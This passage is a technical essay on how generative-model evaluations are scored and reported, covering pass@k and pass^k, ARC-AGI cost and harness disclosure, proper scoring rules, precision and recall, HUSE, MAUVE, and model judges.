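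The same number of submitted answers can take very different amounts of computation to produce. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3, allowed two attempts per task, scored 76% on the first version of the test at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at about $20,000. In March 2025, ARC Prize began publishing a cost beside every score. The winner of the 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the first version at $0.25 per task, though on a different private set of puzzles. With a budget of one dollar per task, it would rank above o3-preview.

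The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 is close to an oracle best-of-*n*. ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2 Technical Report* explains that about nine or ten people tried each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved within two attempts. The human panel therefore scores 100% by design, while the average participant scored 60%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* adds that its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems. A system that scored 70% would be well behind the panel but ahead of the average participant.

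ARC Prize's current rules require retail prices and a clear label for the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. They also cap spending at $10,000 per run and use a single run. Single runs save money but leave noise in the score. If a system had an even chance of solving each of 120 tasks, its score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points.

On ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are small games, the harness mattered more than anything else. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000. In a harness that used OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. (Both costs exceed the $10,000 cap, so there must be exceptions or another way of counting a run.) The most widely shared comparison was 99.9% against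 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

### What developers disclose in 2026

The number of attempts can vary within one set of launch results. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison lists some of OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra, including 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled programs. If this is a pass@4 score with independent attempts, the average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 70% to 99.2%. It would be 70% if every task were equally hard, since $1-0.3^4$ is 99.2%, and 99.2% if the model always solved that share of the tasks and never solved the rest. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's single-attempt score would need to know where in this range Astra's rate falls.

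xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, also from 2026, has the opposite tendency from its Grok 3 announcement. Owen (2026), in *Grok 4.6 Scores 26% and 88% on the Same Benchmark Line*, notes that xAI ran its own model at "high" effort but showed its rivals at their maximum. On one coding benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% at high effort and 70.8% at a higher setting, so the difference may be small. For its rivals, xAI used "the best of self-reported or publicly available results", according to a footnote that Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* quotes. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks.

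The rule in that footnote is another form of best-of-*n*, applied to published results instead of outputs. If three groups test the same model and their results vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the three will on average be 1.7 points too high. The rule therefore favours models that many people have tested. It is generous to competitors, and the footnote makes it easy to correct for, but the models are still not compared equally.

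### When one success is enough

Pass@k is the right metric when the user will have a dependable checker and failed attempts have little consequence. Formal proof meets both conditions. A program such as Lean checks every step, so a proof that passes on the ten-thousandth attempt is as trustworthy as one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their limit for this reason. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, the small Llama model proved more theorems in Lean with many attempts than GPT-4o did with one. The checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended theorem.

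Jailbreaking is another suitable case, because an attacker can often try again for free and will usually recognise success. The chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is then a better measure of the danger than the success rate of a single attempt.

Pass@k is the wrong metric for an agent that handles refunds, even if a perfect checker reviews its work afterwards, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong customer. It is also wrong when people do the checking, unless the evaluation also counts their time, because reading ten candidate contracts can take longer than writing one.

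### What a comparison has to state

Readers need enough information to put two scores on the same terms. For each generator, a report should give:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| *n* | Outputs generated per task, including any discarded before scoring |
| *k* | Attempts that the score allows, and whether they are independent |
| Temperature | The setting, other decoding and effort settings, and the *k* used to tune them |
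| Selector | Oracle, checker, vote, reward model or person, and whether the same test also grades the result |
| Total cost | Price or computation for all attempts, failures and selection included |
| Uncertainty | An interval, and whether it covers new tasks or only new attempts |
| Curve over *k* | The score at every *k* up to *n*, with the selected score beside the oracle score |

For the uncertainty of average scores, Hariri and colleagues give a direct way to judge a difference. If two models score $\mu$ and $\mu'$ with standard errors $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, the relevant number is

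$$z = \frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}}$$

and a *z* of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the order is right. Scores of 62% and 58%, each with a standard error of 3 points, give a *z* of 0.94, or about 83% confidence. The simpler rule of waiting until two 95% intervals no longer overlap is stricter. With these standard errors it requires a difference of almost 12 points, at which the confidence is already 99.7%.

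The curve requires no extra samples, since the *n* samples already provide an estimate for every smaller *k*. Plotting it against cost as well as *k* lets readers find the best generator for their budget, which may be different at one dollar per task than at a hundred.

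## Measures that reward neither repetition nor guessing

Scoring one output against one reference favours a generator that repeats the most typical answer, while keeping the best of many outputs favours a generator that spreads its outputs more evenly than people do. A proper scoring rule avoids both faults because a generator whose probabilities equal the true ones gets the highest possible expected score. The rule is strictly proper if every other generator has a lower expected score.

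### The probability of the reference

The best-known proper rule is the logarithm of the probability that the generator gives to the reference. In the break-in call, where people give reply *i* with probability $h_i$ and the generator gives it with probability $g_i$, the expected score is

$$E[\text{log score}] = \sum_i h_i \log g_i$$

With natural logarithms, Faithful scores −1.03, Even −1.10 and Half-valid −1.79. Fixed assigns zero probability to two of the replies people use, so its score is minus infinity. One reference per prompt is enough, because over many prompts each kind of reply appears as a reference as often as people give it.

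Evaluators usually convert the log score to perplexity. They divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, change its sign and take the exponential, so lower is better. The result depends on how the model splits text into tokens. A reply with a probability of one in $2^{24}$ has a perplexity of 16 if it is six tokens long and 8 if it is eight. Counting bits per byte of text, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does, removes this difference.

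Log scores are also a weak measure of sample quality. Half-valid produces gibberish half the time, so it gives every good reply half the probability that Even does, and its log score is worse by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). This difference is the same for replies of any length. For 100-token replies, perplexity would be only 0.7% higher.

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) points out that an otherwise perfect model would get an infinite perplexity if there were even one test sentence it could not produce. Greedy decoding and top-*p* sampling rule out many sentences, so researchers usually compute perplexity from the model's full distribution and then show human raters outputs from beam search. Hashimoto and colleagues note that this makes one model look both diverse and good, although the two results come from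 different generators.

The log score can't be computed for generators that don't provide probabilities, and other proper scoring rules need even more information. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the log score is essentially the only proper rule that uses just the probability of the answer that occurred. Any alternative also depends on the probabilities of answers that didn't occur, and there are far too many possible texts to add those up.

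### Subtracting the matches between outputs

Two samples are enough to estimate that sum. The Brier score, a proper rule from weather forecasting, is $2g_y - \sum_i g_i^2$ when the reference is reply *y*. The second term is the probability that two independent outputs are the same. An evaluator can therefore draw two outputs, count how many match the reference, and subtract 1 if they match each other. The expected result is

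$$2\sum_i h_i g_i - \sum_i g_i^2 = \sum_i h_i^2 - \sum_i (g_i-h_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is highest when $g_i = h_i$ for every reply. Its values for the four generators are as follows, assuming Half-valid never produces the same gibberish twice.

| Generator | Expected matches with the reference | Chance that the outputs match each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
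| Faithful | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Even | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Half-valid | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The correction removes everything Fixed gained by repeating itself. But it also puts Half-valid ahead of Fixed, although a caller would much prefer Fixed. A generator that produced only ever-changing gibberish would score 0, the same as Fixed, and one that always promised to send someone would score −0.60. The corrected score measures resemblance to people's range of answers, not validity.

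The score is also noisy, since each prompt contributes 1, 0 or −1. If every prompt were like the break-in call, Faithful's expected lead over Even would reach 1.645 standard errors only after about 1,700 prompts. Drawing more outputs per prompt and comparing every pair reduces the noise.

With longer answers the method runs into a worse difficulty, because two independently written texts of a hundred words practically never match. All three comparisons then fail for any generator that varies its wording, so faithful and gibberish generators alike score about zero. Only a generator that repeats itself stands out, with a score of about −1 if it always gives the same text. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, get round this by comparing short runs of tokens. Their model predicts four tokens at a time as a list of numbers and never computes a probability,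 so they couldn't use perplexity. Instead, they give the model the beginning of a real text, draw two continuations, and apply the two-sample formula to the next *n* tokens:

$$\text{BrierLM} = 100\,\left(\text{Brier-}1 \times \text{Brier-}2 \times \text{Brier-}3 \times \text{Brier-}4\right)^{1/4}$$

On ordinary language models, which allow both measurements, BrierLM had a rank correlation of −0.991 with the usual log loss. The correlation was computed across a wide range of models and training stages, so it doesn't show that BrierLM can distinguish two models of nearly equal quality. BrierLM also scores at most four generated tokens following a real text, so a generator that starts its own answers well and then becomes incoherent could still score highly.

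### Near misses without the bland compromise

The same correction works with partial credit. If *s* is a measure of similarity, *x* and *x'* are two outputs and *y* is the reference, the score is

$$2\,E[s(x,y)] - E[s(x,x')]$$

Suppose again that any two different replies from the operator have a similarity of 0.2. Faithful then scores 0.50, Even 0.47 and Fixed 0.20. The vague reply "Tell me more about the break-in", which has a similarity of 0.65 to each of the three good replies, had the best score when only one output counted. A generator that always gives this reply now scores 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30, well below Faithful's 0.50.

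This only works for similarity measures that are positive semi-definite kernels. BLEU doesn't qualify, since swapping the output and the reference can change its value. According to *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), one sample from the target distribution is enough to compute such a score, so these measures can also work with a single reference per prompt.

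The energy score uses distances instead of similarities. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives a version that allows the distances to be raised to any power between 0 and 2. The power must be below 2 because with squared distances the spread of the outputs cancels out, so a generator that always produced the average answer would score as well as a faithful one.

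For text, the distances are between embeddings, so any difference that the embeddings leave out doesn't affect the score. Shao and colleagues trained their 2025 model with an energy score but chose not to use it for evaluation, because its value depends on how their model encodes text as numbers.

### Quality and coverage as two numbers

A single score can't show whether a generator is bad or merely narrow. Precision and recall, which researchers borrowed from image generation, separate the two. Precision is the share of the generator's outputs that fall within the range of human texts, and recall is the share of human texts that fall within the generator's range. Fixed has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, since half of all operators give an answer it never produces. Half-valid has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Faithful and Even score 1 on both measures, because this version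 of them ignores how often each answer occurs.

*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) applied precision and recall to language models. Fine-tuning chat models on instructions and human feedback raised their precision and lowered their recall, which a score combining the two could have hidden.

The weak point is the test for what falls "within the range". The common method turns every text into an embedding and draws a ball around each one, reaching as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour. An output counts as human-like if it lies in any ball around a human text. *Position* (2025) cites the objection that an outlier gets a huge ball. Suppose embeddings were single numbers, *k* were 1, and the human texts lay at 0, 1, 2 and 10. The last text is 8 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball stretches from 2 to 18, and an output at 17 would pass as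 human-like. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) shows that the method can fail even in two dimensions, where two different pentagons get 1.00 for both precision and recall.

### Telling people's answers from a generator's

HUSE, which Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how hard it is to tell a generator's text from a person's. A guesser sees a text that is equally likely to come from either and has to say which one wrote it. The ideal score is twice the error rate of the best possible guesser, so it is 1 if the two sources are indistinguishable and 0 if the guesser is never wrong. This score equals the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum_i \min(g_i, h_i)$. Faithful scores 1, Even scores 0.83, and Fixed and Half-valid both score 0.50.

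A human guesser who sees one reply at a time can't notice that Fixed always says the same thing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best guesser needs only two numbers for each text, its probability under the generator and its probability among human-written texts. They get the first from the generator. For the second, they ask 20 crowd workers how typical the text is and average the ratings. On a set of Reddit comments, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often each sentence occurred. A classifier then guesses the source of each text from the sources of the 16 texts with the most similar pairs of numbers.

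Running the classifier on the human ratings alone gives a quality score. Any further success it has when it also gets the model's probabilities must come from a lack of diversity, and this gives the second part of the split. The summaries here are headlines for news stories, and 1 is the ideal value in every column:

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
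| Summaries | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Conversation | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Human ratings alone clearly favor a temperature of 0.7 on both tasks, whereas HUSE is higher at 1.0. In one example, raters found a person's headline, "NFL's Bills shake up front office", exactly as typical as the model's clumsier headline about the same story, but at 0.7 the model would almost never have written the person's headline. For an editor who needs one headline, 0.7 is still the better choice, since the lost variety matters only to someone who wants the full range.

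HUSE is expensive because it needs about 20 raters for each text, and it requires the model's probabilities. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) add in *MAUVE* that it is unclear how to apply HUSE to generators that give some texts a probability of zero, as top-*p* sampling does. Imperfect ratings can also make the score too high, so a low score shows that a generator's text differs from human text, but a high score doesn't prove that the two are alike.

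### MAUVE and the choice of embedding

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues proposed in the same paper, requires neither raters nor probabilities. It compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones in four steps:

1. A language model, originally GPT-2 Large, turns every text into an embedding.
2. An algorithm sorts all the embeddings, human and generated together, into clusters (500 by default).
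3. The evaluator counts what share of each collection falls in each cluster.
4. A formula compares both sets of shares with mixtures of the two. This produces a curve that trades off text people wouldn't write against text the generator fails to produce, and MAUVE is the area under it.

MAUVE would be 1 if the generated text and the human text had identical distributions. When the largest version of GPT-2 continued web pages, greedy decoding scored 0.02, plain sampling 0.88 and top-*p* sampling 0.94. Across eight combinations of model and decoding method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human the text seemed.

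The greedy score is so low because greedy decoding made GPT-2 repeat itself within a text, not because it gives the same answer each time. Tests of this kind normally use one output for each of many prompts, so a generator that picked one human-like answer per prompt at random and always repeated it would score as well as one that reproduced the full range of human answers. Measuring diversity for a single prompt would require comparing several outputs with several human answers, which again means collecting multiple references per prompt.

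Later work found other weaknesses in MAUVE. In *SOL*, Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026) replaced words at the start of texts with random ones, and the damage didn't show in the MAUVE score. MAUVE uses the model's internal state after the last word, which retains little about the beginning. They also found that the score changes with the number of texts and clusters, and hadn't stabilized even with 5,000 texts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) agrees that scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable, but says that rankings stay consistent.

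The choice of embedding model is a bigger problem because it can also change the rankings. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) reports that weaker embedding models inflate the score, and that several common ones read only the first 75 to 256 tokens. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, compared MAUVE with three other measures of the distance between collections of text. All four gave nearly the same ranking when they used the same embeddings, but changing the embeddings could move one model from second place to ninth.

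Some of the disagreement concerns diffusion language models, which start from noise and refine many words at once. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) gives the expected order of scores as human text first, ordinary language models second and diffusion models last. MAUVE didn't produce that order at any of the five text lengths tested. Kornhardt and colleagues propose a distance that uses a language model's internal states at every word of a text. In their tests it agreed with human rankings better than MAUVE did, though it still depends on the model that supplies those states.

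### When every attempt has to succeed

If a checker is available, a generator's outputs don't have to resemble human text, and we can measure its reliability directly. Pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, is $p^k$ when the success rate is *p*. An agent that handles 95% of refunds correctly has a 36% chance of handling twenty in a row correctly.

As with pass@k, one can estimate it from *n* samples of which *c* pass:

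$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 8 successes in 10 samples, the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252, or 0.22, while the estimate of pass@5 is 1, because any five of the samples include at least one success. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.8 for $p$ in $p^k$ gives 0.33. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, and the equivalent shortcut for pass@k underestimates it.

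G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that at least a fraction τ of the *k* attempts succeed. Depending on τ, this can require anything from one success to all *k*. As *k* grows, G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, the share of tasks with a success rate of at least τ. *Beyond Pass@k*, by Dragoi and colleagues, explains that Liu and colleagues used G-Pass@k to study stability and concentrated on values of τ from 0.5 to 1.

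To illustrate their own measure, Dragoi and colleagues imagine one model that solves every task half the time and another that solves half the tasks every time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With eight attempts, the stricter requirements separate them:

| Successes required | Every task, half the time | Half the tasks, every time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 (pass@8) | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| At least 4 of 8 (τ = 0.5) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
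| At least 6 of 8 (τ = 0.75) | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| All 8 (pass^8) | 0.004 | 0.50 |

Guessing scores poorly on the stricter rows. The guesser with 30 possible answers, whose pass@100 was 96.6%, has a pass^2 of 0.1%. Valid variety doesn't lower the score as long as the checker is right, so Fixed, Faithful and Even would all have a pass^10 of 1. Checker errors matter more as *k* grows. If the checker wrongly rejected 1% of good outputs, a perfect generator would have a pass^50 of 61%.

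### Judges that see one output at a time

A caller's operator has no checker, but another model can assess whether a reply is sensible. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys such methods. Some metrics learn to predict human ratings. Others test whether the output agrees with the input, for instance by comparing answers to the same questions about an article and its summary. This works for summaries but not for stories, which must add things that aren't in the prompt. More recent methods ask a language model for a grade, though Ito and colleagues warn that small changes to the instructions can alter the grade and that judges tend to favour longer answers.

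Without a reference, a question about injuries no longer loses marks because someone else asked about the time. A perfect judge would give Fixed, Faithful and Even full marks and Half-valid half marks. But the judge still doesn't reward diversity. Franca and Tong show that, for any score given to single outputs, always producing the highest-scoring output does at least as well as any other strategy, by the same averaging argument as under exact match. If a judge rated the question about injuries 0.9 and the other two replies 0.8, Faithful would average 0.83, and a generator that always asked about injuries would get 0.9.

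Franca and Tong showed an extreme case of this with generative perplexity, a popular score for diffusion models that measures how predictable their outputs are to another language model. One of their generators prints the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over. Its perplexity was 19.6, better than 11 of the 12 trained models and close to the 17.1 of real web text, but its MAUVE score was only 0.004.

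Language models make better judges. Three of the four that Franca and Tong tried ranked all their nonsense generators below every trained model. But the judges couldn't detect repetition across outputs either. CoBit-M, a diffusion model whose samples closely resembled one another, came last of the 12 trained models on measures that compare whole collections of text. The judge that agreed best with human raters ranked it third, while the raters themselves ranked it ninth, although they made only 300 comparisons in total.

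### Counting different valid answers

Counting the distinct answers that a judge marks valid rewards variety but not nonsense. In ten outputs, Fixed produces one kind of valid reply, Faithful averages 2.9 kinds, and Even averages slightly more. Half-valid averages 2.5 kinds but also produces five pieces of gibberish, so the share of invalid outputs has to be reported with the count.

NoveltyBench, a benchmark from 2025, samples several answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier groups those that would serve a user equally well. The number of groups measures diversity. A second score adds up the quality of only the answers that differ from earlier ones.

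The result depends on which replies the classifier treats as the same. "When was this break-in?" and "What time did it happen?" should count as one reply, and a classifier that separated them would reward rewording. Unlike the two-sample score, a count of valid kinds doesn't depend on how often people give each answer. This suits a list of suggestions, where a good idea that few people would have is worth as much as a common one.

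### Showing the judge a reference

Evaluators often give a model judge a reference answer, which helps with questions that the judge can't answer itself. If the question has only one right answer, this is harmless. With an open prompt, the judge may mark down a valid reply for differing from the reference. Suppose it gives full marks to a reply that matches and deducts a fraction *b* from every other valid reply. A generator that gives only valid replies then has an expected score of

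$$1 - b + b\sum_i g_i h_i$$

This brings back the original penalty, multiplied by *b*. With a deduction of 20%, Fixed scores 0.90 and Faithful 0.876, a gap of 0.024, which is a fifth of the 0.12 gap under exact match. That could still decide a close comparison, and more prompts wouldn't remove it. The same thing can happen with the metrics Ito and colleagues describe, in which another model writes a reference when there is no human one.

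The size of *b* depends on the judge and its instructions. To measure it, an evaluator can have the judge grade "Is anyone hurt or injured?" twice, once beside a reference question about injuries and once beside one about the time. Both references are valid, so the average difference between the two grades over many prompts is the penalty for disagreeing with the person who wrote the reference.
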